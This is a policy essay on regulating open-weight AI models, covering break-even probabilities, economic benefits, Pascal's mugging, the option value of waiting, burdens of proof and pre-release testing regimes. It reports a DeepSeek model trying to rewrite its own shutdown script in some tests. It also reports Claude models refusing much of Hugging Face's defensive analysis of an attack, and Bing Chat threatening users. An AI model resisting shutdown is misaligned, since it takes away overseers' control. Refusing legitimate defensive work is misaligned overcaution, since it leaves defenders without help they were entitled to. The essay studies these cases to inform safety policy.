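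Fixing the bar in advance lets developers plan around it and prevents a regulator from recalculating p* for every model, which would let the regulator reach almost any answer by adjusting the inputs. This is the best argument for a single bar, but a law could fix a separate bar for each kind of restriction and still be predictable.

If an equivalent model will soon be available from abroad, the restriction does little to stop criminals, but honest users also lose less because they can switch to the foreign model. If B in the last row fell from $10 billion to $4 billion for this reason, the break-even probability would be 8% instead of 20%. The argument that a ban is useless because everyone will download a Chinese model therefore also implies that the ban would cost users little. It may still be expensive for the domestic developers who lose those users.

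### What open models save their users

The most detailed figures for B are about money. In *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, Nagle and Yue (2025) studied OpenRouter, a service that sells developers access to many companies' models and handled just under 1% of the market. In the summer of 2025, open models on OpenRouter cost an average of $0.23 per million tokens (the word fragments that models process), compared with $1.86 for closed models. Any company with suitable computers can host an open model, and some models had as many as 19 competing hosts.

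Nagle and Yue estimate that customers across the whole market would have saved about $24.8 billion in 2025 if everyone using a closed model had switched to an open one whenever it was both cheaper and better on benchmarks. They also estimate that if open models had not existed, their users would have paid between $350 million and $1.23 billion more, assuming they switched to the cheapest closed model that was at least as good. Most of the $24.8 billion was a saving that customers had chosen not to make, so the second estimate is closer to what a restriction would have cost users, though supporters of openness are likely to quote the first.

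The choice between these values of B greatly changes the break-even probability. If the preventable harm is $300 billion, the break-even probability is 8.3% with a B of $24.8 billion and 0.12% with a B of $350 million.

The small figure is probably too low. It leaves out the value of adapting models and of the knowledge that spreads from them, which Nagle and Yue think could be larger than anything they measured. It also leaves out the downward pressure that cheap open models probably put on the prices of closed ones. The figure is also old, and open models' share of use has since grown. They accounted for about 20% of the tokens on OpenRouter in 2025, but Tunguz, in *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models*, reports 69.1% in a later snapshot. Developers on OpenRouter can switch models easily, so the wider market has probably moved less.

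However, both estimates cover every open model, and a restriction on one frontier release would leave the older and smaller models in use.

Some of the loss would also be a gain for closed developers. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, found that models priced 10% lower had only about 0.5–0.7% more use. If customers respond this weakly to prices, many would keep using AI after a restriction and pay closed developers more. A regulator who counts only society's total loss would leave most of that extra payment out of B, but one who also cares who gets the money might include it. However, the study compared different models at different prices and did not observe what customers do when a cheap model disappears.

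### Benefits without a price

Research is probably the clearest benefit not counted in the savings figures. People who study how a model works internally need its weights, and NTIA's *Restrict the Availability of Model Weights For Dual-Use Foundation Models* warns that restrictions could slow work on safety and bias as well as on capabilities. One group that wrote to NTIA cited researchers who used the weights of a small model, Mistral 7B, to cut the computing needed for fine-tuning by a factor of ten. Nobody has put a value on such work. A regulator could preserve some of it by giving vetted researchers access to restricted weights, but this would exclude people the regulator didn't think to vet.

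The privacy and reliability benefits of open weights are hard to quantify. Open weights let users keep confidential data in-house, and Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) adds that electric cars and rescue drones can't wait for data to travel to a distant server and back. Avoiding that delay is a real advantage of open weights, but it is a weak argument against restricting frontier models, because a model with trillions of weights is too large to run on a drone.

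The most vivid evidence on defensive use is still Hugging Face's response to the attack by OpenAI's models in July 2026. Brookings recounts that the company first tried to investigate with Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable, but the models refused much of the work because their safeguards treated analysing an attack like launching one. Hugging Face then used a compressed version of GLM-5.2, which helped it work out what had happened. A closed developer could avoid such refusals by giving trusted defenders a less restricted model, so how much restricting open-weight models would harm defenders depends on whether and how quickly closed developers do this.

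Price matters to defenders too. *Open Models, Closed Minds* (Stout, 2026) argues that a $200-a-month subscription cannot protect billions of devices, while open models running locally could check messages for fraud or review security logs at that scale. The argument is plausible, but the paper does not estimate how many attacks this would prevent, or how many additional attacks the same models would enable.

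Stout also warns that a ban would give a few American firms "a legally protected moat". Those firms could charge more and use the profits to lobby for keeping the ban. The Microsoft letter adds that it is a security risk for everyone to rely on a few closed models, which are "single points of failure". Neither Stout nor the letter estimates how large these effects would be.

The evidence on economy-wide effects is mostly analogy. Özcan and colleagues found few studies of the economic effects of advanced open-weight models and inferred possible benefits from related fields. They cite estimates that open science contributes €65–95 billion a year to the EU's GDP and that open-source software will add about 2.2% to national GDPs in the long run. But a model's weights are not much like source code, which programmers can read and correct line by line. Narayanan and Kapoor rejected the same kind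 of reasoning by analogy when forecasters compared AI with the industrial revolution.

Evidence from financial markets is also inconclusive. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) found that long-term bond markets moved in opposite directions after releases of open and closed models. Investors may have expected open models to produce more growth, but the paper notes that they may also have expected more existential risk.

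Much of this research comes from people with a stake in the answer. For example, *Open Source AI is Transforming the Economy* (Nagle, 2025) presents a review that Meta commissioned from the Linux Foundation's research arm when Meta was a leading developer of open models.

### Whether anyone has measured a chilling effect

Brooks's rule covers measures that discourage open releases as well as those that forbid them, so B should include models that developers keep closed because they fear the law. Economic theory gives good reason to expect this. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* points out that firms cannot get back most of what they invest but can usually postpone investing. Uncertainty therefore makes them wait, and a stable, credible policy may do more to encourage investment than a tax incentive. A developer deciding whether to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on an open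 model might similarly wait while legislators argue about liability.

Measuring the effect is much harder, because it requires counting releases that never happened and knowing why. No published study seems to have done this. *Modeling the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (2025) scores each developer's openness from 0 to 1 and works out how rules would change developers' incentives. That can show whether a rule might make them more or less open, but not how many models the public has lost.

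Developers also keep models closed for reasons unrelated to regulation. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* observes that leading American laboratories do not release even their older models, partly because they fear distillation. Blaming legal risk for every unreleased model would therefore greatly overestimate the chilling effect of regulation.

The evidence on B is good for prices in 2025, anecdotal for defence and research, and almost non-existent for chilling effects and dependence on a few firms. The last two are at least as poorly measured as the chance of an AI-enabled epidemic. A regulator who refused to consider unmeasured harms would also have to ignore most of the harm from restriction.

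### When the possible loss has no limit

The formula has a weakness that gets worse as L grows. Somebody who wants a restriction can justify it by describing a large enough disaster, as long as nobody can prove that its probability is zero. With B at $10 billion and e at 30%, raising L from $1 trillion to $100 trillion lowers the break-even probability from 3.3% to 0.033%. If the worst case is the death of all eight billion people alive, and each life is valued at $10 million, the break-even probability is about one in 2.4 million. Including everyone who might have been born in the future would lower it much further.

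The result is Pascal's mugging. In Bostrom's (2009) dialogue of that name, a mugger who has forgotten his gun asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal to hand over his wallet in return for a reward delivered by magic. Pascal thinks there is one chance in 10 quadrillion that the mugger can and will keep the promise. The mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion extra days of happy life. The expected gain is 100 happy days, and the wallet is worth only one to Pascal, so he hands it over.

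*Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* removes the magic from the story, so assuming that the mugger is lying no longer answers the argument. Its mugger asks for a drink in a pub and relies only on plausible facts about how long humanity might last and the minute chance that an everyday action could affect its future.

Either side of the dispute over open weights can use a Pascal's mugging argument, which relies on a tiny chance of an enormous loss. If a restriction had a one-in-a-billion chance of delaying a discovery that would save countless future lives, B would also grow without limit, and the regulator would be dividing one enormous made-up number by another.

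Most serious forecasts about open models involve probabilities far larger than the one in Pascal's mugging. Righetti's two central estimates of the annual chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker were both above 0.1%, and people insure their houses against smaller risks. The comparison with Pascal's mugger is fairer when someone multiplies a tiny added risk from one release by the value of all future generations.

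### A confidence floor as the remedy

*How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* proposes the most direct solution, which is to treat very small probabilities as zero however much is at stake. It argues that anyone who doesn't will, in some situations, very probably end up poor and close to death for no good reason.

It is difficult to decide what counts as very small. If a regulator ignored any probability below 0.1%, a long series of releases, each just below this limit, would be exempt, however large their combined risk. Kokotajlo (2018) adds in *Tiny probabilities of vast utilities* that it is hard to find a rule that dismisses long-shot efforts to protect the distant future without also dismissing seatbelts, voting and safer nuclear reactors.

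Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, show that every way of weighing tiny chances of enormous rewards has an unattractive consequence. In their example, a dying person has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket worth ten years that works with a probability of 99.9%, then for one worth 100 years with a probability 0.1% lower, and so on. Each exchange looks like a bargain, but after 50,000 of them the person holds a ticket for an unimaginably long life with less than one chance in 10²¹ of working, and dies that night. Accepting every exchange is reckless, but stopping at a particular ticket means rejecting a vastly greater reward because of a tiny increase in risk. The only alternative is to deny that if A is better than B, and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

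A confidence floor is one way to stop exchanging tickets. It sometimes gives strange results, but that doesn't refute it, because every alternative does too.

Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down* offers the version of the argument closest to what Brooks needs. On this view, a regulator may sometimes treat a tiny probability as zero because the evidence is too coarse to estimate it, and not just because it is small. A survey of experts might distinguish 1% from 10%, but it could not distinguish one in a billion from one in a trillion. A case for restriction that depends on the second difference therefore has no evidence to support it.

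This is a convincing reason to ignore the mugger, but it doesn't extend to a disputed estimate of a few per cent, where the evidence may be poor but does not point to zero. Suppose the chance that a release is dangerous is equally likely to be 0.1% or 10%, which averages about 5%. If a restriction costs $10 billion and would prevent $300 billion of harm from a dangerous release, it would prevent about $15 billion of harm in expectation. A floor that required 90% confidence that the chance of danger exceeded the break-even point of 3.3% would block the restriction, at an expected net cost of about $5 billion.

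The floor could still be worth having if officials can't tell honest estimates from invented ones. If the 10% figure is invented and the true probability is 0.1%, the restriction would waste about $9.7 billion. In this example, the floor does more good than harm if more than about 35% of such alarming estimates are invented. A regulator who could check where the estimates came from would do better without the floor. So a floor mostly protects against gullible or biased officials, and how high to set it depends on how much a government trusts its officials.

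### The value of waiting before an irreversible act

So far we have assumed that the regulator must decide once, with whatever evidence is available. Two papers changed how economists think about decisions that people can postpone: Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) and Henry's *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (1974). Henry considered a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. He proved that planners who replace uncertain values with their averages will make irreversible decisions too often, even if they are not averse to risk.

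OECD's *Quasi-option value* shows why, using a forest that its owner can either keep or clear for farming. Nobody yet knows how valuable the forest is. An owner who commits now to keeping it for ever will get a total of 320 if it proves valuable and 60 if it does not. Keeping it for now and clearing it later is worth 140 in either case, so an owner who waits to find out will get 320 or 140. Quasi-option value is the increase in expected value from being able to wait and learn. Clearing the forest now eliminates that value, because nobody can put the forest back.

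Publishing weights, like clearing the forest, cannot be undone, while keeping them private for now leaves the option to publish later. So if better evidence is on its way, poor evidence is a reason to wait for it, whereas Brooks treats poor evidence as a reason to allow a release.

*Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect* (Narain, Hanemann and Fisher, 2002) explains that waiting can be the best choice even when it has a downside, and argues that this is also generally true when the choice is one of degree, such as how much to invest. But the OECD notes that there is nothing to gain from delay if nothing can resolve the uncertainty. Three months of testing might show whether a model can help a novice make a virus, but it would not show how many people would try, so uncertainty about that number is no reason to wait.

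Arrow and Fisher also assumed that the information would arrive whatever the decision-maker did. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, calls this independent learning. The assumption is only partly true of AI models. Testers can measure a model's abilities before release, and closed models with similar abilities may already be in use. But some facts emerge only after publication, such as what thousands of strangers can do by modifying the weights. Keeping the weights private delays learning these facts as well as the risk, although a period of hosted release can provide some of the information.

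### Testing first, worked through

Suppose, using invented figures, that a regulator thinks a new open-weight model has a 2% chance of being dangerous. Restricting it would prevent $300 billion of harm if the model is dangerous and would cost $10 billion either way. A test would delay the release at a cost of $1 billion. It catches 80% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones. The regulator can permit the release now, restrict it now, or test the model and restrict it only if the test flags it.

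Compared with immediate release, outright restriction prevents $6 billion of expected harm (2% × $300 billion) but costs $10 billion, a net loss of $4 billion.

For testing, the steps are:

1. The model is dangerous and the test catches it with a probability of 2% × 80% = 1.6%. This prevents 1.6% × $300 billion = $4.8 billion of expected harm.
2. The model is safe and the test flags it anyway with a probability of 98% × 10% = 9.8%.
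3. The regulator therefore restricts the model with a probability of 1.6% + 9.8% = 11.4%, at an expected cost of 11.4% × $10 billion = $1.14 billion.
4. The delay costs $1 billion whatever the result.

The expected gain is 4.8 − 1.14 − 1 = $2.66 billion. Testing is better than either immediate choice because it avoids the cost of restricting most of the safe models.

If the test flags the model, the probability that it is dangerous rises from 2% to about 14% (1.6 / 11.4). If the model passes, the probability falls to about 0.45%. The break-even probability is 3.3%, so the regulator should restrict a flagged model and allow the release of one that passes.

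A flagged model has a 14% chance of causing a $300 billion loss, so it is still probably safe. A law that required the regulator to be 90% confident of danger, or even to think danger more likely than not, would allow its release. The test could then never change the decision, and the $1 billion would be wasted. A government that wants to test models before release needs a bar low enough for the results to affect its decision.

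The best choice depends on the initial probability:

| Initial probability of danger | Gain from restricting now | Gain from testing first | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | −$8.5bn | −$0.8bn | Release now |
| 2% | −$4.0bn | $2.7bn | Test first |
| 5% | $5.0bn | $9.7bn | Test first |
| 15% | $35.0bn | $33.0bn | Restrict now |

Testing first is the best option when the initial probability is between about 0.9% and 12%, so forecasters whose estimates differ by a factor of ten could still agree to test. Testing also reduces the loss from a false alarm. If the true probability was only 0.1%, a regulator who believed an exaggerated estimate would lose $9.7 billion by restricting the model but only about $1.8 billion by testing it first.

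At an initial probability of 2%, the test would be worth running even if it caught only 35% of dangerous models. Hong's trial had about the same chance of detecting a doubling of novices' odds of success. But a trial like that takes months to run and report, so waiting for one would probably cost much more than $1 billion. However, $1 billion may overstate the cost of three months without one model, since all open models together saved their users at most $1.23 billion in 2025.

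The numbers also hold only if the test examines the model people will actually use. According to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), Concordia AI found that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 12% of tests with the provider's filters on and 40% with them off. Anyone who downloads the weights can run them without the filters, so only the 40% figure is relevant to an open release.

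DeepSeek adopted its own test-first policy in December 2026. It now approves hosted services and downloadable weights separately, and when it plans to release a model's weights, it tests the model without the hosted service's safeguards. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) describes three tiers, which DeepSeek applies separately to cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. In the lowest tier, DeepSeek can publish a model weaker than the strongest existing open model. In the middle tier, a model that matches or exceeds that model needs further analysis, safeguards and approval. In the top tier, DeepSeek will not publish the weights without documented evidence that the model is far enough below its red lines.

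The bottom tier fits the formula, because a model weaker than those already available adds little to L. Under the top tier, weak evidence counts against release, which is the reverse of Brooks's rule. However, DeepSeek judges its own models and can change the policy at any time.

### Whether restriction is irreversible too

The case for waiting depends on a government being able to lift a restriction later and get back what it gave up. Lifting a restriction is legally simple, but some of its effects might last.

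Customers who build their products around a closed model may find it expensive to switch. A developer that has dismissed its open-model team may not hire another. If American developers stop publishing, people elsewhere may settle on models from Chinese developers, who have kept releasing them despite years of predictions that Beijing would make them stop. Meinhardt and Nong (2025), in *Beyond DeepSeek*, think widespread adoption of those models could change which countries' technology the world relies on. There is some evidence that temporary barriers have lasting effects. Stout cites a study of American export controls on China from 2007, which reduced imports of the targeted goods in the short term but also led the affected Chinese firms to spend more on research and file more patents in the controlled technologies.

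The OECD chapter describes a similar problem with climate change, where the money spent on cutting emissions may be impossible to recover and the warming caused by delay may be impossible to reverse. When both losses could be permanent, the regulator still has to compare how large each would be and how soon it would set in. Published weights become impossible to recall within hours. Dependence on closed or foreign suppliers builds up over years, so a three-month delay would cause little of it, while a five-year ban might cause a great deal.

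A short delay could also turn into a long ban if officials never end it or the firms that benefit lobby to keep it. In the worked example, suppose there is a 10% chance that a regulator who starts a test will restrict the model permanently, whatever the result. The expected gain from testing then falls from about $2.7 billion to $2 billion. Testing would still be better than immediate release unless that chance was above 40%. A law could reduce the chance by making every delay expire on a fixed date unless the regulator publishes a reason to extend it.

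A wrongful release might also permanently damage openness. Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel warn in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that a single major misuse could turn the public against open models altogether. They note that OpenAI postponed gpt-oss in July 2025 for more safety testing and then published it. Supporters of open weights had to wait a few more weeks for that model, whereas a disaster caused by an untested one could deprive them of every later release.

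## Who must produce the evidence

The law's default affects who has a reason to run and pay for the tests. The law could let a developer publish a model's weights unless somebody shows that the release would be dangerous, or it could require the developer to keep them private until somebody shows that the release would be safe. When the evidence is thin, the default decides whether the developer may release the weights, so whoever it favours gains from keeping the evidence thin.

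### What each default rewards

Suppose an open release is worth $500 million to its developer and a safety test costs $5 million. Both figures are invented. Suppose also that the test has an 11.4% chance of flagging the model, as in the worked example on testing, and that a flag blocks the release.

| Default | Developer's expected gain without a test | With a test |
|---|---|---|
| Release unless danger is shown | $500m | $438m |
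| Withhold until safety is shown | $0 | $438m |

Under the first default, running the test costs the developer $62 million on average, mostly because it might find evidence for a restriction. Under the second, the same test is worth $438 million to the developer. Requiring a minimum level of confidence for restrictions gives developers under the first default even more reason to avoid testing, because doing so also keeps the government's evidence below the threshold.

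Under the second default, developers would want their models tested, but they would prefer an easy test. If a more lenient tester flagged only 2% of models, switching to that tester would be worth $47 million to the developer. Companies that sell closed models would also gain whenever tests of a competing open model were inconclusive. Officials who feared blame for a disaster would have little reason to say what evidence would satisfy them.

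Safety is also harder to show than danger. One success proves that a model can carry out a simulated attack, but to be 95% confident that the model succeeds less than 1% of the time, testers would need 299 failures in a row. At the $46 per run that AISI estimated for GLM-5.2, those runs would cost about $14,000, which is affordable. But the result would cover only one network and one way of using the model.

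Lawyers divide the burden of proof into the burden of production, which is the duty to bring evidence, and the burden of persuasion, which is the risk of losing if the evidence does not convince. A law can place these burdens on different parties, for example by requiring an AI developer to run the tests and the government to prove its case.

### The case for a high standard

*A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, 2024) makes the best-known case for demanding strong evidence. Its 17 researchers wrote during the dispute over SB 1047, a California bill on frontier models that the governor vetoed. They argued that "highly committal policy" should require evidence of the risks that meets "a high evidentiary standard", because major legislation without a clear understanding of those risks may do more harm than good. For example, they found no solid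 evidence for the computing-power thresholds that the EU and the Biden administration had chosen to decide which models their rules cover.

They supported transparency requirements for advanced models, suggested a registry of capable ones, and wanted an early-warning system that combined laboratory tests with reports of real misuse. They also proposed a blueprint that, like Karnofsky's if-then commitments, would set out in advance how to respond to possible findings. This could let people who disagree about whether a danger will appear still agree on what to do if it does.

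Stanford HAI's *Top Scholars Call for Evidence-Based Approach to AI Policy* (2025) introduced a follow-up in the journal *Science* by 20 scholars, including many of the same people. The follow-up put more weight on producing evidence. It recommended creating incentives for testing before release, requiring major companies to disclose their safety practices, and legally protecting outside researchers, whose attempts to get around a model's safeguards often breach its terms of service. It also acknowledged that tobacco and fossil fuel companies had used uncertainty to hold off regulation.

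The kind of evidence a law accepts matters as much as the amount it demands. Health officials usually look for randomised trials or observational data, while economic officials also rely on theory and forecasts. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) accepts modelling and simulation as well as observed harm. Evidence could meet a high standard of that kind before a disaster, but not the standard set by the strictest reading of the July 2026 open letter.

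The 2024 statement does not define "highly committal". The phrase most naturally means a policy that is costly and hard to reverse, which describes a permanent ban on open weights but not a duty to report test results. On that reading, publishing a frontier model's weights is also highly committal. The researchers set a standard only for the government's commitments, so their argument supports release by default only if a company needs less justification to take an irreversible step than a government needs to stop it. That is a respectable view about liberty, but evidence about AI could not establish it.

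### The case that the evidence is skewed

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, reply that the available evidence is skewed. Companies choose what to disclose. When Microsoft's Bing Chat began threatening users in February 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong. Researchers also study what they can measure. They can easily count a model's openly prejudiced statements, for example, but models trained not to make such statements still show subtler bias.

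Industry also pays for much of the research. In 2023, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were among the 20 organisations with the most papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Casper and colleagues add that five of the 2024 statement's authors, including a vice-president at Meta and co-founders of AI companies, had business ties that it did not disclose. The *Science* article listed such ties. These ties are a reason to check the argument carefully, but they do not make it wrong.

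Casper and colleagues take their historical evidence from industries that called for more research while people were being harmed. They quote a doctor who told Congress in 1965 that it should take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence", and compare this with a 2024 letter from members of Congress who opposed SB 1047. The similarity is uncomfortable, but it does not show that the letter was wrong, because the evidence differed. By 1965 there was already strong evidence that smoking caused cancer, whereas the results of the best trial of AI in a biology laboratory were consistent with either modest help or none. They also chose cases where delay turned out badly. To show that demands for evidence usually mislead governments, they would need to count the cases where the feared harm never occurred.

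The skew may not always favour open release. Closed developers also publish safety research, and some of them would gain from limits on their open rivals. The harms of restriction are hard to measure too; for example, evidence on chilling effects is missing. A regulator should therefore ask who produced each finding and what they stood to gain, without assuming that every error understates the danger.

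The strongest part of the paper is about incentives inside companies. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice that warns engineers against putting safety concerns in emails, because a plaintiff's lawyer may later show them to a jury. If nothing obliges a company to document dangers, the company is safer not doing so. A confidence threshold then rewards the company again, because the government can't use documents that were never written as evidence for a restriction.

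Their remedy depends on a distinction between substantive rules, which limit what developers may do, and process rules, which govern how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule, while a requirement for nutrition labels is a process rule. Casper and colleagues accept that limited understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but they argue that it is a reason to adopt process rules, which would produce the missing evidence. They list 15 such measures, including registration of frontier models, independent risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers.

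The two papers therefore disagree less than their titles suggest. Both would allow transparency duties now and would require better evidence before a ban. They differ on measures in between, such as compulsory testing that can end in a refusal. The testing requirement is a process rule, but the power to refuse is substantive, so a law that contains both needs a separate justification for each.

### Whether testing duties chill open releases

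Open developers can object that a process rule may stop a release as effectively as a ban. Casper and colleagues answer that the burdens of such rules are usually much lighter than those of a ban, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have already publicly committed to the most demanding measures. They give no cost figures. The three companies sell mainly closed models, so their willingness is weak evidence of how a university or small company that publishes weights would manage.

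A large developer could probably afford the tests, based on rough estimates. In its worst-case study of gpt-oss, OpenAI assumed an attacker with a computing budget of at least $1 million. Spending that much on a similar exercise would add 0.5% to the cost of a model that took $200 million to produce. A trial with human volunteers might cost a few million dollars more. The delay would probably matter more to the developer than the money, because a competitor may publish first.

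If the duty extended to everyone who modifies a model, running the $14,000 test on each of the 160,000 modified Qwen models would cost about $2.2 billion. That is nearly twice Nagle and Yue's highest estimate of what open models saved their users in 2025. A law could avoid most of this cost by placing the duty on the original developer of a frontier model, and on others only if they substantially increase its dangerous abilities.

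Some of the 15 measures are also harder on open developers than on closed ones, whatever their size. One would require developers to report how people use a model after release, which they cannot see if the weights are downloadable. Another would let courts compare a defendant's safety documents with those of its competitors. An open developer would look worse than a closed one in that comparison because it gives up control of its model, so it might keep its weights private.

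So the objection is valid against particular duties but not against testing as such. The Manhattan Institute has proposed a safe harbour for open weights, a legal protection from liability for people who meet stated conditions. If those conditions included publishing the results of adequate tests, developers would gain legal certainty by producing evidence, and the duty might encourage some releases that uncertainty now prevents.

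### NTIA's three steps and what became of them

In July 2024, NTIA gave the US government most of the work of producing evidence. Its report found too little evidence either to justify restricting open weights or to rule out restrictions permanently. It recommended that the government proceed in three steps.

1. Collect evidence. Agencies would do their own research, fund outside work and, where they had the authority, require audits of certain closed models. The audits would give early warning of what open models could soon do.
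2. Compare the evidence with thresholds. For each risk, officials would choose indicators in advance, set a level for each one, and list possible responses. They would also track the lag between closed and open models, which NTIA called the "policymaking runway".
3. Act if the indicators cross the thresholds and the added risks substantially outweigh the added benefits. Responses could range from measures elsewhere, such as checks on the sale of dangerous materials, to limits on the weights themselves.

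NTIA thought that limits on weights "should require significant evidence of risk". This resembles Brooks's position, but NTIA paired the requirement with a programme for finding such evidence. Warning signs from closed models could trigger its thresholds before an open model posed the same danger. NTIA also admitted that the government lacked the capacity to monitor many of these risks or respond to them effectively.

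The programme soon lost political support. President Trump rescinded the executive order that had commissioned the report. Paul Hastings' *White House Releases AI Action Plan* describes how the new administration's plan encouraged open-weight models. The plan also called for building an "evaluations ecosystem", so it kept the idea of collecting evidence but not NTIA's thresholds.

US policy returned to testing with an executive order on 2 June 2026. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, the order authorised the National Security Agency to decide which systems count as "covered frontier models" and to set up a voluntary process for developers to submit them for review before release. McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* adds that developers would share a model up to 30 days before giving it to other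 partners. That may be long enough for a set of cyber tests but is far too short for a laboratory trial.

The public has seen little of the results. In June, officials told CAISI to stop publishing its reports, though it was expected to keep testing models internally, according to a Wall Street Journal story cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. CAISI's joint assessment of Kimi K3 with the British institute still appeared in July. The Office of Senator Budd (2026) released a letter asking the White House about the instruction. In August, Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, asked the Commerce Department why CAISI had lost two leaders and could not publish its assessments.

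The White House finalised its voluntary testing framework in August but had not released it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the White House later declined to give key documents about the framework to a non-profit that had sued for them. By November the testing centre, now called CAISSI, had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported. Officials there had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026).

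This history shows a weakness in leaving the whole burden to the government. A threshold that only the government can meet offers no protection if officials choose not to investigate or withhold what they find. Secrecy can also harm developers, since officials could justify a restriction with findings that nobody else can check. Some details of a dangerous ability should stay secret, but an independent judge or panel could examine them in private.

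Relying on companies instead is also a problem, because they can choose who tests their models. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* says that AI safety claims "rely entirely" on tests by the companies or by assessors they select. That criticism is fair for most models, but "entirely" is too strong because the British institute publishes its own tests. If a clearinghouse chose the assessors, developers could not pick the ones with the easiest tests.

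### Two procedures that count thin evidence against release

Özcan and colleagues, at the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, propose the opposite default for the most advanced models, under which developers would publish weights only with "credible evidence that risks can be effectively mitigated". Government safety institutes would develop the tests and risk thresholds. A developer could then present a safety case, a structured argument that links precise claims about a model's safety to the evidence for them.

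Under their proposal, most models could remain open without anyone first proving them harmless. A model above the thresholds but useful to science could go to approved researchers, much as UK Biobank shares medical data only with people it has vetted. Other researchers could use the model in a closed computing environment without receiving the weights.

If a regulator asks for "credible" evidence, its decision could depend on which report it receives. Özcan and colleagues themselves describe two reports on AI and biological weapons, one from the US National Academies and one from the research organisation RAND. Both found that current systems could not create such a weapon without substantial human expertise. But the National Academies concentrated on specialised design tools and RAND on general chatbots, and RAND conveyed far more urgency.

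Mitigation is also hard to prove for open weights, because users can remove most safeguards. A developer might do better to show that the model lacks the dangerous ability. If the model has the ability, there may be no evidence that would satisfy the test. Özcan and colleagues accept that some future models may never qualify for open release. Their standard would in effect ban the open release of those models, and its supporters should defend it as a ban.

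Tse and colleagues, whose framework comes from Concordia AI and Z.ai, leave the decision to the developer but set more conservative triggers for open models. A trigger is the level of dangerous ability at which a developer must take extra precautions. They argue that this level should be lower for open models than for closed ones, because more people can modify an open model and nobody can limit how they use it. One skilled team could remove the safeguards and republish the model for people with no technical skill to download.

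The developer therefore has to test the worst case, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, and then places the release in one of three zones. In the green zone, the risk is broadly acceptable even after hostile modification, and the developer can release the weights. In the yellow zone, it uses a staged or restricted release, and in the red zone, it suspends the release. A change in training, tools or the form of release requires new tests, so approval of a hosted model would not cover the release of its weights.

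Tse and colleagues do not say how much lower the trigger should be, and a developer could easily correct for the same danger twice. Suppose a closed model triggers precautions when it scores 60 on a test of dangerous ability, and hostile training typically adds 10 points. For an open model, the developer could either lower the trigger to 50 and test the unmodified model, or keep it at 60 and test the model after training it as an attacker would. Doing both would require extra precautions for a model that scores only 50 even after hostile training. A further reduction might still be right because more people would have access to an open model, but it would need its own justification.

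They also let the threshold depend on how well a society can absorb the harm, for instance by checking orders of synthetic DNA. This makes sense for a service available in one country. But published weights reach every country at once, including those with the weakest defences, so a developer who relied on the checks in its own country would underestimate the risk.

### What "cannot rule out" means

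Two closed developers applied a similar rule in 2025. When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 in May, it used stricter protections that its policy reserved for models able to significantly help people with basic technical training who wanted chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 could give such help, but had concluded that it could no longer rule this out, as it had for earlier models. It tightened security around the weights and added filters aimed at such weapons.

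In July, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that could browse the web and carry out tasks, as having "High" capability in biology. It said it had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but it switched on the safeguards for that level as a precaution.

Hong's laboratory trial shows how the "cannot rule out" standard differs from a demand for proof. Its 95% confidence interval put novices' success rate with AI at between 0.24 and 2.62 times the rate without it. Suppose a company's policy required safeguards if AI at least doubled the success rate. The trial neither showed a doubling nor ruled one out, because the range extends both below and above 2. A company that waited for proof would do nothing, while one that followed "cannot rule out" would add the safeguards. If the threshold were a fivefold increase,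 the trial would rule it out and neither company would need to act.

The standard therefore requires a stated threshold and a test good enough to show that the model falls below it. It does not require absolute safety. OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss, an open model, came close to meeting such a requirement.

| Procedure | Who produces the evidence | What happens if it is inconclusive |
|---|---|---|
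| NTIA | Government, with compulsory audits where appropriate | Release remains legal while monitoring continues |
| Özcan and colleagues | Developer, using tests from safety institutes | Weights of the most advanced models stay private or go to vetted users |
| Tse and colleagues | Developer, testing the worst case | Uncertainty counts against full release |
| Anthropic and OpenAI, 2025 | Developer | The company adds safeguards and keeps the model in service |

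### From company policy to law

Only NTIA wrote its procedure for a government. The others are voluntary or were written as recommendations. A rule that suits a company's own product may be a poor basis for restricting other people's products.

One difference is that a false alarm burdens an open developer far more than a closed one. Anthropic and OpenAI could add filters, keep selling access, and relax the filters if later tests were reassuring. Anyone who downloads open weights can run the model without such filters, so the equivalent precaution for an open developer is usually to keep the weights private. The closed companies' decisions therefore don't show that the same standard would be a light burden for open developers.

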